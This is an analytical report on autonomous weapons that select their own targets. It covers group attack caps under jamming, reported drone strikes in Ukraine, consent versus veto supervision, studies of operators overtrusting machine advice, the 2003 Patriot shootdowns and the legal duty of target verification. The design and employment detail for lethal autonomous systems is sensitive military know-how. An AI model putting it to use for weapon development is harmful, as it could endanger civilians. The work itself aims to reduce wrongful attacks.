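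Shared errors also matter when the weapons don't confirm each other's choices. Suppose ten weapons each encounter one civilian lorry of the same unfamiliar type, and each has a 5% chance of attacking it. On average they make half a wrong attack per mission, whether or not their errors are related. If the errors are independent, five or more wrong attacks happen only about once in 16,000 missions. If the errors coincide completely, all ten weapons attack lorries in one mission in twenty. Tests of single weapons would give the same average error rate in both cases.

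### Limits for the whole group

A limit of one attack per weapon still allows ten weapons to make ten attacks. Suppose each searches its own 20 square kilometres, none of the areas contains a real target, and the wrong-attack rate is 0.005 per square kilometre. Each weapon then has about a 10% chance of making a wrong attack. If their errors are independent, the group has a 63% chance of making at least one wrong attack, the same as one weapon searching all 200 square kilometres. The single weapon can make only one wrong attack, but the group has about a 25% chance of making two or more.

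A commander who expects three launchers in the zone could send ten weapons to find them quickly and cap the group at three attacks. If the weapons all mistook lorries for launchers, the cap would keep the group from using up all ten weapons. To apply the cap, the weapons need a shared count of attacks, which they can keep in several ways even when messages fail to arrive.

If each weapon counts only the attacks it receives reports of, a lost message makes its count too low. Suppose ten weapons share a cap of three attacks, and jamming splits them into two halves that can't communicate before any weapon has attacked. Each half could then make three attacks, six in total. If every weapon is cut off from the rest, all ten could attack, in conditions where people are also least able to intervene.

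A central counter can enforce the cap if every weapon must get its permission before attacking. But a weapon without a link to the counter can't attack, even if it has found a real launcher and the group has made no attacks. Operators could instead give three of the weapons permission before launch. The cap then holds without any link, but the weapon that finds a launcher may be one of the seven without permission. Weapons could pass permissions to each other, as long as a lost message can destroy a permission but never duplicate it.

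All these methods have to count a weapon that stops transmitting as having attacked, even though it may only have crashed or lost its link. Dunkel notes that a munition destroyed in its own attack can't report whether it succeeded, so a cap should count attacks when weapons commit to them, before the outcome is known. With a limit of three, if two weapons have announced attacks and two others have gone silent, the safe count is four and the rest should hold back. This will sometimes waste a weapon and spare a real target, but ignoring silent weapons risks exceeding the limit.

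A cap on total attacks also needs a limit on attacks per object, or the group could use all three attacks on one lorry. People may reasonably allow two attacks on a hardened target and only one on anything else. They should also limit how far a weapon can move in response to another weapon's report. If it may leave its sub-area whenever another weapon reports a target, the sub-area's boundary no longer limits where it can strike. A sensible rule would keep each weapon inside the ground that people have checked, whatever the others report.

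Changes to the limits have to reach every weapon. If a commander adds a new clinic to the list of excluded places during the search and only nine of ten weapons receive the update, the tenth can still attack there. If each weapon has to acknowledge the change, the commander can at least see which ones haven't. If the commander can't reach a weapon, only a limit set before launch, such as a short search time, can reduce the danger.

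## What combat use has shown

Wrong attacks are harder to count in combat than in simulation, where researchers know which objects are real targets and can count every error. After a real strike, investigators have only wreckage, witnesses and statements from people with an interest in the outcome. They first have to establish whether the weapon chose its own target, because a drone that steers itself into an object picked by a person can look the same from the ground as one that picked the object itself.

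The table lists the main reported cases, with the best-supported first.

| Case | Best evidence that the weapon chose the object | Closest arrangement | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | Recovered computers and code, examined by Ukrainian investigators | Bounded search zone around a single site | People's choice of site, and the drone's flight path |
| Russian V2U drones, from February 2025 | A recovered computer and an intelligence agency's account | Probably a bounded search zone | Unknown |
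| Ukrainian tests in Crimea, 2026 | A former minister's statement | Probably a bounded search zone | None reported |
| Ten Ukrainian quadcopters, about 2024 | A developer's statement | Open engagement within a set area | Unknown |
| Libya, 2020 | A suggestion in a UN report | Unknown | Unknown |

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, about six small Russian drones flew into the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia without transmitting radio signals. Their operators had launched them toward a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front line. According to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, one drone hit an apartment building and exploded near people who had taken shelter. Three people died of their injuries: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48.

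The New York Times published an investigation of the strike on 24 August. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary by a Russian news outlet, explains how Ukrainian investigators believe the drone worked. An operator programmed the drone, a cheap fixed-wing model called a Molniya, to fly to a site such as a petrol station. As it approached, it picked an object its software had learned to recognise, such as a propane tank.

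The Molniyas that the investigators examined carried video cameras but no antenna for contact with an operator. They contained Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which cost a few hundred dollars. The data on them was unencrypted, so specialists could view the terrain images used for navigation and the code listing the kinds of object to attack. Three days before the strike, Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's defence ministry, warned that Russia was using an autonomous Molniya around the city in large numbers, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia* (2026). His warning is more useful as evidence because he gave it before these deaths and so can't have been trying to explain them.

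The list of object types is the best evidence that the drone selected its own target, since a weapon that only has to find one assigned tank again has little need for such a list. A missing antenna is good evidence that nobody was steering the drone, although Homeland Security News Wire says only that it "apparently" had none. Even without an antenna, a person could have chosen the target by loading a picture of one particular tank before launch. The computer doesn't prove that the drone selected a target either, because the same module provides final guidance in a larger attack drone, according to an analyst quoted in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Reportedly Shoots Down Russia's New AI-Powered Shahed-136 Drone*.

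Even so, the list shows what the software could recognise, but not what it did on this flight. Because the drone hit a wall first, the point of impact can't be used to determine which object it had chosen, or whether it had chosen one yet. Accounts of its training also differ. Most mention propane tanks, but *Російські дрони з ШІ самостійно обирають ціль*, from the Ukrainian site Цензор.НЕТ, lists petrol stations among the objects. If the software recognised only whole stations, and people had already picked this one, the drone had little left to choose.

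Outsiders have checked only part of this. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the recovered modules were Jetson Orins, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. Ukrainian officials showed reporters the wreckage of two such drones, but Meduza notes that the newspaper's article doesn't show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. Ukrainian officials and specialists interpreted the code, and Russia has not publicly confirmed their interpretation, according to Outlook India. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called this the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians. That seems fair if "documented" means that one side's investigators have examined the hardware.

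If the investigators are right, this was a very small bounded search zone. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that the drone failed to get around a building, and nothing suggests that the recogniser mistook one object for another. A weapon with an assigned target could make the same flight error.

The more serious failure was the human decision to send the drone to a petrol station next to an apartment building. None of these reports mentions any military use of the station. Irtafax's *рф атакувала інфраструктуру та АЗС у Запоріжжі, є жертви* reports attacks on several of the city's petrol stations that day, with staff and drivers present. A perfect recogniser would have guided the drone to the propane, which might have killed more people. Without a link, nobody could have called off the attack.

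### Ten drones near Bakhmut

In June 2026, the Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy described to New Scientist a test that a Ukrainian unit had carried out about two years earlier near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine. Ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes, then switched to a "Terminator" mode in which they searched an area and attacked what they found. The operators saw no video and couldn't intervene, according to the Ukrainian site Главком's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*. The unit later sent piloted drones to check the results. Kokhanovskyy said the targets included "a couple of soldiers, one truck", according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*.

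Kokhanovskyy supplied the technology but didn't oversee the test himself. HuffPost Greece's *Εξολοθρευτές στο μέτωπο* adds that no recording of the attacks exists. The claim that the drones killed these soldiers is therefore an inference from what the piloted drones found later, and on an active front, other weapons could have killed them.

The reported test has little independent confirmation. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) says the Ukrainian government hasn't confirmed it and probably won't, since its official position is that it doesn't field such weapons. An officer from a unit that wasn't involved told New Scientist that his unit always keeps an operator in control, which neither supports nor contradicts the claim.

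The closest support for Kokhanovskyy's account comes from the New York Times investigation, which, according to Tom's Hardware, reported that Ukrainian quadcopters killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024. Tom's Hardware cites the former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov in the same sentence, but it isn't clear whether he confirmed this himself, or whether it refers to the test Kokhanovskyy described. Kokhanovskyy has a commercial reason to exaggerate what his technology can do, but he is less likely to have made the story up entirely, because he was describing something his government prohibits.

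The drones searched a set area, and their batteries must have limited the search time. But Kokhanovskyy said that everything they found there would die. If that is accurate, there was little or no limit on the kind of target, so the test comes closest to open engagement. The area would then have been the only means of distinguishing Russian soldiers from anyone else.

Other Ukrainian developers are more cautious. They worry that AI could confuse Russian and Ukrainian soldiers because the two dress alike, according to VietNamNet's *Cuộc chạy đua vũ trang AI mới làm thay đổi cục diện*, which relays a BBC report. One company, DevDroid, makes a remote-controlled machine gun that detects and tracks people, but has left out automatic fire because it fears the gun could shoot the wrong people.

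Kokhanovskyy named only a few targets for ten drones. The other drones may have attacked the same targets, crashed, found nothing, or hit something that nobody identified. Without knowing what happened to them, nobody can tell whether the recogniser or the area limit failed.

### Other reported cases

Russia has used the V2U drone in combat since February 2025. Ukraine's military intelligence agency took one apart and found an Nvidia module. The agency believes the drone searches for and selects targets itself, according to the OECD's *Russian V2U AI-Powered Strike Drone Deployed in Ukraine* (2025). An analyst quoted by UNITED24 Media compares the module to a self-guiding warhead, which could mean that it guides the drone only on its final approach.

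A second entry in the same database, OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025), claims that V2Us have attacked groups of people, including at markets. If so, the deaths in Zaporizhzhia may not have been the first of their kind. But the summary is software-generated and gives no date or place for any market attack, so it is more useful as a lead for investigators than as evidence.

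Fedorov has said that Ukraine tested a fully autonomous system in occupied Crimea against fuel stores and military equipment, and that it killed no civilians. He was in a position to know about the tests, but his claim about civilians is harder to accept without more detail, because Ukraine can't send investigators into Crimea to examine what the weapons hit.

On 29 October 2026, Beskrestnov said that dozens of autonomous Molniyas were attacking in the Zaporizhzhia area every day. He also described a drone from Crimea that struck a Ukrainian port. Главком's *Росія почала застосовувати дрони, які самі знаходять цілі* reports that this drone found a specified object, which sounds more like a target it was assigned than one it selected.

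More worryingly, Beskrestnov says such drones can look for warehouses, which the software recognises partly by the lorries parked nearby, and for gatherings of people and vehicles, according to Новини.LIVE's *Флеш*. A supermarket depot would match the warehouse profile, and a busy market would match the profile for gatherings. In both cases the recogniser could work as intended, and the fault would lie with the people who chose the profile.

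The evidence for earlier claims is weaker. A 2021 UN report suggested that a Turkish Kargu-2 quadcopter might have attacked autonomously in Libya in 2020, but Главком notes that nobody confirmed any deaths. HuffPost Greece mentions 2023 reports of Ukrainian drones finding and striking vehicles without human help, with no reported casualties.

### Hits on targets that people chose

Most combat drones with onboard recognition use it for final guidance. An operator picks the object, and the software keeps the drone on course for the last few seconds, even if jamming cuts the link. Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* describes one example, the Bumblebee, made by a venture backed by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. With Ukraine's newer interceptors, an operator likewise selects the incoming drone and gives the order to engage. Because operators choose the targets, the successes of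 these drones are not evidence that a weapon can choose targets well.

Reports can blur the difference between choosing a target and choosing when and how to attack it. Firstpost's *Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how to attack Russian military* (2025) describes groups of drones that coordinate their own attacks, but a person may still have chosen the targets.

Ukraine's defence ministry said in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of the year, according to Hindustan Times. This figure counts hits, and calculating a hit rate would also require the number of attempts. Suppose an army launched 1,000 AI-guided drones in January and 400 hit their targets. If it launched 20,000 in September and 4,000 hit, hits would have risen tenfold while the hit rate fell from 40% to 20%.

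The ministry also ran tests that month in which each drone had to lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it without help from the pilot. These tests are useful for assessing final guidance but measure little of what matters for target selection. A drone could hit the right vehicle every time after a person has pointed it out and still mistake a farm lorry for a target when searching alone.

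### Why combat reports give no error rate

To calculate how often weapons attack the wrong object, investigators need the number of wrong attacks and the number of times people used the weapons to select targets. Russia knows how many Molniyas it launched and with what settings, while Ukraine sees where they land, so each side holds a different part of that information.

Counting wrong attacks is difficult even with access to the site. On the day of the Zaporizhzhia strike, the regional governor reported a hit on the grounds of a petrol station (Шподарева, 2026, *До двох зросла кількість загиблих внаслідок удару Росії по АЗС у Запоріжжі*), but later accounts describe a hit on an apartment wall. He may have meant a different drone. In another attack on a petrol station in the city, a drone started a fire and killed one person. УНН's *Армия рф атаковала АЗС в Запорожье* doesn't say how the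 drone was guided, so that report isn't enough to count the attack as autonomous.

Video often doesn't show whether a person or software was steering a drone. *El dron, el hombre y la pregunta*, an opinion piece in MDZ, argues that viewers can't tell for certain from footage of a drone chasing a vegetable seller in the Kherson region. It reports that short-range drones killed or injured 677 civilians near the front in June 2026. Investigators also have to distinguish deliberate attacks from accidents. *Killzone* (2025), a report by the Ukrainian human rights group Truth Hounds, lists signs that an operator has lost control of a drone, but treats them as supporting information, not proof.

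Some cases are more likely to come to light than others. Journalists are more likely to investigate deaths in a city than a burnt tractor in a field. Drones that fail to explode leave the most intact computers, so specialists may learn most about weapons that malfunctioned. A drone without a data link may leave neither video nor an operator's log, as Small Wars Journal points out, so even the army that launched it may not know what it hit.

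Because of these gaps, a single confirmed wrong attack is compatible with very different error rates. As an invented example, suppose 30 drones attack each day for 60 days, or 1,800 in total, and investigators confirm one wrong attack. Dividing one by 1,800 gives an error rate of about 0.06%. If investigators identify only one in every hundred wrong attacks, the true number is about 100 and the rate is nearly 6%. If it is also true that only a tenth of the drones were selecting their own targets and they made all the wrong attacks, the rate among them is about 56%.

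A report of no wrong attacks has a similar weakness. If Ukraine had tested its system in Crimea 20 times and verified that every target was correct, the true error rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. That limit would apply only to similar targets, such as fuel tanks at a military depot, and not to lorries on a public road.

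## What commanders and operators can still control

Commanders can't look up a weapon's error rate in combat reports, but people can still influence what it attacks, from years before launch until a few seconds before impact. Its designers can change almost everything about it, but they don't know where commanders will use it. By the time an operator is watching a strike, they may know exactly which lorry is at risk, but they can only decide whether the attack goes ahead.

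### From design to review

| Stage | What people know | What they can change | What they can't change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and testing | The training data, and error rates in the conditions they tested | Sensors, software, target profiles and what the operator sees | Where and against whom someone later uses the weapon |
| Approval | Test results and intended uses | Whether to field the weapon, and for which targets and surroundings | Errors that the tests missed |
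| Mission planning | Orders, and intelligence about the area | Kind of target, area, time, excluded places and number of weapons | The trained model and the operator's screen |
| Activation | The latest reports | Whether and when to launch | What happens in the area afterwards |
| Supervision in flight | What the weapon's sensors send back, and any other reports | Consent or veto, and sometimes the limits | What the sensors can't detect |
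| Abort | Which object the weapon is about to strike | Whether the strike goes ahead | Anything once the weapon is too close to turn away |
| Review | Logs, wreckage and witness accounts | Later missions, training and software | The strike itself |

Design mistakes can later look like operator errors. *Machine Failing* (2024) traces several military accidents to the way armed forces buy and develop software. In one of them, the USS *John McCain* collided with an oil tanker in 2017, killing ten sailors. The US Navy initially blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software. The Navy's review noted that designers tend to add automation without considering its effect on operators trained on older equipment.

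*Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which the number of actions available to a human overseer significantly affected how accurately the overseer decided. An operator can't redesign the screen during a mission to change the number of options it offers.

The officials who approve a weapon can refuse it or restrict its use, but they depend on the developers' tests, and a software update can make their approval out of date. Mission planners know much more about the valley or town where the weapon will be used, but may know little about how the model fails. Schraagen notes that targeting can involve hundreds of people over months. The information a commander needs may therefore be spread among many people, with no one having all of it.

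Activation is the last stage at which a commander can be sure a decision will take effect, because cancelling a launch doesn't require a radio link to the weapon, but any later order does.

Reviewers can use records of a strike to prevent the next mistake. *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, 2021) recommends logging a system's inputs, actions and outcomes. However, a munition without a data link may leave no log.

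### Consent, veto and no intervention

People can supervise a weapon after activation in two ways. With consent, often called having a human "in the loop", the weapon attacks an object only if a person approves. With veto, or having a human "on the loop", it attacks unless a person stops it. If no intervention is possible, all human control comes from choices made before launch.

Consent and veto differ most when the operator does nothing, whether because they are distracted or undecided or because they never received the message. A weapon that needs consent then holds its attack, which may let a real target escape, while a weapon subject to veto attacks, which may kill civilians. If jamming cuts the link, the operator can no longer veto an attack, and the weapon operates without human intervention unless its designers have made it hold fire when it loses contact.

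Operators' control also depends on how far they are from the weapon. The crew of a ship's close-in gun could physically disable it if it stopped obeying commands, as Schraagen points out, but nobody can do that to a munition 50 kilometres away.

The time available can determine whether supervision works at all. In an invented example, a weapon first detects a vehicle two kilometres away and flies straight toward it at 50 metres per second, leaving 40 seconds before impact.

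| Step | Time needed |
|---|---|
| The weapon detects and classifies the vehicle | 4 seconds |
| The image reaches the operator | 2 seconds |
| The operator studies it and decides | 15 seconds |
| The reply reaches the weapon | 2 seconds |
| The weapon carries out the order, including any turn away | 5 seconds |
| **Total** | **28 seconds** |

The operator has 12 seconds to spare. If haze hides the vehicle until it is one kilometre away, only 20 seconds remain. The machine's steps and the messages take 13 of those, which leaves the operator 7 seconds for a decision that needs 15. A weapon that needs the operator's consent then flies past without attacking, but one that attacks unless the operator vetoes it strikes the vehicle while the operator is still looking at the picture.

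Adding a second weapon causes a similar problem, even in clear weather. At the original distance, the operator has at most 27 seconds to judge an image. If two weapons send images at the same moment, studying both takes 30 seconds, so the second answer arrives 3 seconds late. The operator could hurry, but a few seconds may only be enough to read the machine's label and agree with it.

A loitering munition can circle until the operator replies, so requiring consent has little downside if the target is parked. When a gun is defending a ship against an incoming missile, there is no time to wait. The case for firing without consent is therefore much stronger for missile defence than for a search for parked lorries.

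### How much of the outcome the person determines

An operator who must approve every attack may still have little influence on which objects the weapon attacks. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to measure that influence. They take the uncertainty about the outcome that remains when we already know the machine's output, and divide it by the total uncertainty about the outcome:

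**Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)**

Z is the outcome, attack or no attack, and Y is the machine's classification of the object. H stands for entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of zero. H(Z | Y) is the entropy of the outcome for someone who already knows the classification. Resp(Z) runs from 0, when the classification determines the outcome, to 1, when the classification gives no information about it.

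Suppose a machine labels half of all objects as targets, and the operator follows each kind of label 99% of the time. Before we know the label, an attack is as likely as not, so H(Z) is one bit. Knowing the label reduces the uncertainty to about 0.08 bits, so the operator's share is about 8%. An operator who follows the machine 95% of the time has a share of about 29%, and one who always follows it has a share of zero, even with the authority to refuse every attack.

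Douer and Meyer also calculate what a perfectly rational operator would do. They describe the operator and the machine by their sensitivity, which is how well each can tell targets from other objects. If the machine's sensitivity is more than twice the operator's, the operator's share falls below 20%. If it is more than three times the operator's, the share is close to zero, because the operator does best by usually accepting the machine's answer.

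The human share rises again if the operator and the designers disagree about which errors are worse. An operator who is far more worried about killing civilians than the designers were should rely less on the machine, even if it is better at recognition. If the machine is three times as sensitive as the operator, a large disagreement of this kind raises the human share from under 10% to 40–50%.

The formula measures how far the outcome depends on something other than the machine, which is different from how well the operator supervises the machine. An operator who ignores the machine and tosses a coin scores 100%, while one who checks every object carefully and finds that the machine was always right scores zero, the same as one who approves everything without looking.

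The model also leaves out time, as Douer and Meyer acknowledge, so consent and veto can receive the same score. In the timing example, they lead to opposite outcomes whenever the operator runs out of time. The model can show that a right to approve attacks doesn't guarantee influence, but it can't be used to choose between consent and veto in a fast engagement.

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the theory on 60 students. The students judged whether rectangles came from a longer or shorter group, as if inspecting factory parts, while a red or green signal showed a classifier's output. In three of the four combinations of human and machine ability, the students' measured share was within 13 percentage points of the prediction. In the fourth, where students did a hard version of the task with an accurate classifier,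 the predicted share was 12% but the measured share was 46%.

These students overestimated their own ability and gave the classifier too little weight. They would have done better by following its signal every time. More human influence made the results worse, so a high score for human influence isn't a sensible goal in itself.

*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) presents three further measures for reviews after an accident. Two of them apply to a single past decision. The measures may help investigators avoid blaming an operator who had little real influence, if they can establish what information the operator and the machine each had.

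### When people follow bad advice

People can also trust a useless machine too much, which is the opposite of the students' mistake. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) simulated drone strikes with 135 participants in a laboratory and 423 online. Participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which it had carried. After they answered, a robot gave its opinion. They could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

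The robot's advice was random, though the participants didn't know this. When it disagreed with them, they reversed their identification 58.3% of the time in the laboratory and 67.3% online. Accuracy was 72.1% in the laboratory and 65.0% online before the advice, and fell to 53.8% and 41.3% in the cases where the robot disagreed. When the robot agreed, participants who kept their answer became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale.

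The task didn't resemble real target identification, and Holbrook and colleagues didn't intend it to. Participants couldn't check the image again for the missing symbol, and their average confidence before the advice was only about 55 out of 100. Deferring to a reliable machine would be reasonable in that position, but participants wrongly assumed this one was reliable, and nobody told them afterwards whether their answers had been right. Operators in war may also wait a long time to find out whether they were right, or never find out.

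In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave people a better chance to check. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice from a supposed AI system or human analyst and could change their answer.

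In the easier rounds, where all the identifying features were at least partly visible, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. Those percentages include trials where the advice was correct. When the researchers counted only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between participants, the estimates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

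Military training may explain the difference, but the experiment can't establish that, because the cadets were also better at the task and were surveyed three years later. In practice rounds without advice, they were 77% accurate, compared with 52% for the public, which is about what guessing would give. More usefully for commanders, cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when told that testing was still under way. The public showed almost no such difference.

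Both groups reportedly rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure is harder to interpret. The number of trials is about what we would expect if the researchers counted every easy round with AI advice, including those where the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. Some participants may therefore count as having rejected advice when they kept an answer that was already right. Kahn and colleagues caution that their measure can't distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own judgment.

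Even the public followed wrong advice much less often here than in the drone simulation. The measures differ, since wrong advice could match a participant's own wrong answer, but being able to check probably helped. An operator who has a clear picture and time to study it is therefore likely to be a better safeguard than one who sees only a label and a score.

The Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* describes shoot/no-shoot simulations in which participants didn't necessarily take the AI's information into account. A commander therefore can't assume that adding an operator will catch errors, or that giving the operator better software will reduce them, so testers have to measure the person and the machine together.

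### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. In March 2003, one destroyed a British Tornado, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. On 2 April, another shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. According to SpaceNews, a battery also locked on to an American F-16 between these incidents.

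The Tornado's identification system had failed, and the Patriot crew had about 60 seconds to decide whether the approaching dot was a bomber or an Iraqi missile, according to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004). That is longer than the whole engagement in the timing example, but it was not enough because the crew lacked reliable information that could show that the machine was wrong.

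Batteries were also looking for very few real targets among many friendly aircraft. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports that in the first 30 days the batteries might have had to counter nine ballistic missile attacks, while aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. If a battery had examined every sortie once and mistaken one in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false alarms alongside the nine real attacks.

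The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put the rate of friendly fire at 18% of engagements. This matches two aircraft out of 11 engagements, which are too few to estimate the future rate reliably. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 52%.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the US defence secretary, found that the Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic, according to MIT Technology Review. After the shootdowns, commanders barred crews from using the fully automatic mode, according to The National Interest's *Fact*. That gave crews a larger formal role, but they may still approve the same mistake if they rely on the same radar and faulty identification. The Army laboratory went further, recommending automation designed around effective operator control and reassessing how much expertise crews need, according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*.

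### When people misidentify targets

Kahn and colleagues write that when the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress. More trust in the system might have saved 290 people, whereas the three airmen killed by Patriots might have lived if operators had trusted that system less.

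In December 2024, a US Navy ship shot down an American Super Hornet over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a Houthi missile, according to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*. Both crew members ejected safely.

People on the ground can also be wrong even when all their information agrees. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a decision he made in August 2009, when he led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan. His unit had been fighting in the mountains for 20 hours. Radio intercepts indicated that enemy fighters were closing in, his snipers reported movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised the team to fire, but they fired on the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded, one of them by a ricochet that nearly blinded him.

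If the snipers and machine-gunners knew about the intercepts, they may have expected to see the enemy, so the three sources may have been no more independent than two weapons with the same software. We can't tell from the account how often soldiers make this mistake, because it describes only one decision.

Ramos concludes that people should keep the decision to kill in close combat on the ground, where a child crouching by a road might be playing, hurt or planting a bomb. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. He also thinks software that flagged contradictions between his sources might have changed the outcome in 2009. His case supports using software that way more than it supports leaving the decision to people, since a highly trained person made the decision and got it wrong. But a machine given the same misleading reports might have made the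 same mistake, and it couldn't have recognised its responsibility afterwards, as he did.

### What a commander needs to know

Stumborg and colleagues collected 565 questions about the risks of autonomous systems and sorted them into 13 categories, including the adequacy of testing, the presence of protected people, and the mission's duration and area. They suggest that commanders use the questions as a checklist before an operation. To set limits on a search, a commander most needs to know the weapon's error rate in similar conditions, how many civilians are present, how old the intelligence is, and what the weapon does if it loses its communications link.

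Suppose a commander is considering a two-hour search along a country road. In tests on similar terrain, the weapon examined 3,000 independent civilian vehicles without an error, so its error rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. Yesterday's reconnaissance counted 40 civilian vehicles an hour, so the weapon would examine about 80 during the search. If no real target appeared, the chance of a wrong attack would be up to about 8%.

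If civilians have since started to flee along the road and traffic has tripled, the weapon will examine 240 vehicles and the risk rises to about 21%. The commander could bring the risk back to 8% by cutting the search to 40 minutes, but only if someone reports the change. Day-old intelligence may be good enough for an empty desert but useless for a road near a moving front line.

An operator with a veto could also reduce the risk. If tests show that operators stop half of the weapon's mistaken attacks, the risk over the full two hours falls from 21% to about 11%. That benefit disappears if the link to the operator fails, unless the weapon then holds fire.

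If the weapon's developers had tested it only in the desert, the commander would have no error rate for calculating the risk on this road. The responsible choice would then be to assign the weapon a particular target, have it search an area that people have established is free of civilians, or not launch it. A commander who doesn't know what the weapon will do without a communications link should assume it will keep attacking.

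## What the law of targeting requires

A commander who estimates an 8% risk of a wrong attack still has to decide whether launching would be lawful. No treaty sets a maximum percentage. Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective and that no other rule of the Protocol protects it. This duty of target verification is also customary law, so it binds states that never joined the Protocol.

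People can fulfil this duty before launch if they assign the weapon a target. If the weapon will choose what to attack, lawyers disagree about whether people can still fulfil the duty before activation or whether the weapon has to carry out part of it afterwards.

### How much checking is enough

The law requires attackers to do "everything feasible" to verify that a target is a military objective. An early draft would have required them to "ensure" this, but governments found that unrealistic. Feasible means practically possible in the circumstances, taking account of both humanitarian and military considerations, such as the danger to a reconnaissance crew. Because the duty concerns effort rather than results, an attack that mistakenly hits a civilian target after careful checks may be lawful. An attack on mere suspicion can break the law even if the target turns out to be military.

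*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that critics misunderstand the principle of distinction when they conclude that a weapon violates it by recognising targets unreliably. That seems right for a single honest mistake. But a commander who knows that a weapon often mistakes lorries for launchers, and sends it along a busy road anyway, can hardly claim to have done everything feasible.

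Sari finds from their military manuals that states also disagree about how sure an attacker must be. Britain presumes that an object is civilian only if the doubt is "substantial". Norway requires that the target is more likely than not to be lawful, while France and Spain require reasonable certainty. The United States requires a good-faith belief and rules out mere speculation. Sari thinks no fixed threshold can be right, because the certainty required depends on the military advantage and on the danger if the attacker is wrong.

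Even Norway's standard can be hard for a weapon to meet. In the first invented example, two-thirds of the objects the weapon accepted were real targets, but that share would fall to about a sixth in an area with a tenth as many targets. With the same confidence threshold, the weapon would meet Norway's standard only in the first area. A manufacturer therefore can't build the legal standard into the weapon as a fixed score, and someone has to choose the threshold for the area where the weapon will search.

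### The four parts of the duty

Sari divides target verification into four tasks:

- gathering information about the object
- assessing how reliable that information is
- legal characterisation, or deciding whether the object is a military objective that may lawfully be attacked
- individuation, or confirming that the object about to be struck is the one that the other three tasks concerned

In NATO's targeting cycle, approval at headquarters isn't enough, because the crew must still positively identify the target. The British manual gives the example of an enemy headquarters that stops being a military objective once the unit using it deploys elsewhere.

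Sari's main claim is that the duty applies to the actual object attacked, not to its category. The Protocol refers to "the objectives to be attacked", and courts have read the law the same way. An international tribunal trying a commander for the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town looked for credible intelligence about the specific target and found none. In a later case, appeal judges refused to treat the character of a whole area as proof that attacks there were lawful. Even if a commander correctly decides that rocket launchers are military objectives, that doesn't establish that the object the sensor has detected is a launcher rather than a lorry.

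If Sari is right, nobody can complete the duty to verify a target at activation, because no target has been chosen yet, so the weapon must do at least part of the verification. The table shows how he divides the work for two weapons, one modelled on the Harpy and the other on a hypothetical SPICE-250 that searches an area for several kinds of vehicle.

| Part of the duty | Harpy-like weapon | SPICE-like weapon |
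|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | People compile a library of hostile radar signals, and the weapon detects emissions in its area | People build the target profiles, and the weapon searches for vehicles |
| Assessing reliability | People set how certain a match must be, and the weapon applies that standard to each signal | People set the standard, and the weapon applies it to learned visual features |
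| Legal characterisation | People decide before launch that hostile air-defence radars are military objectives | People decide before launch which kinds of vehicle are military objectives |
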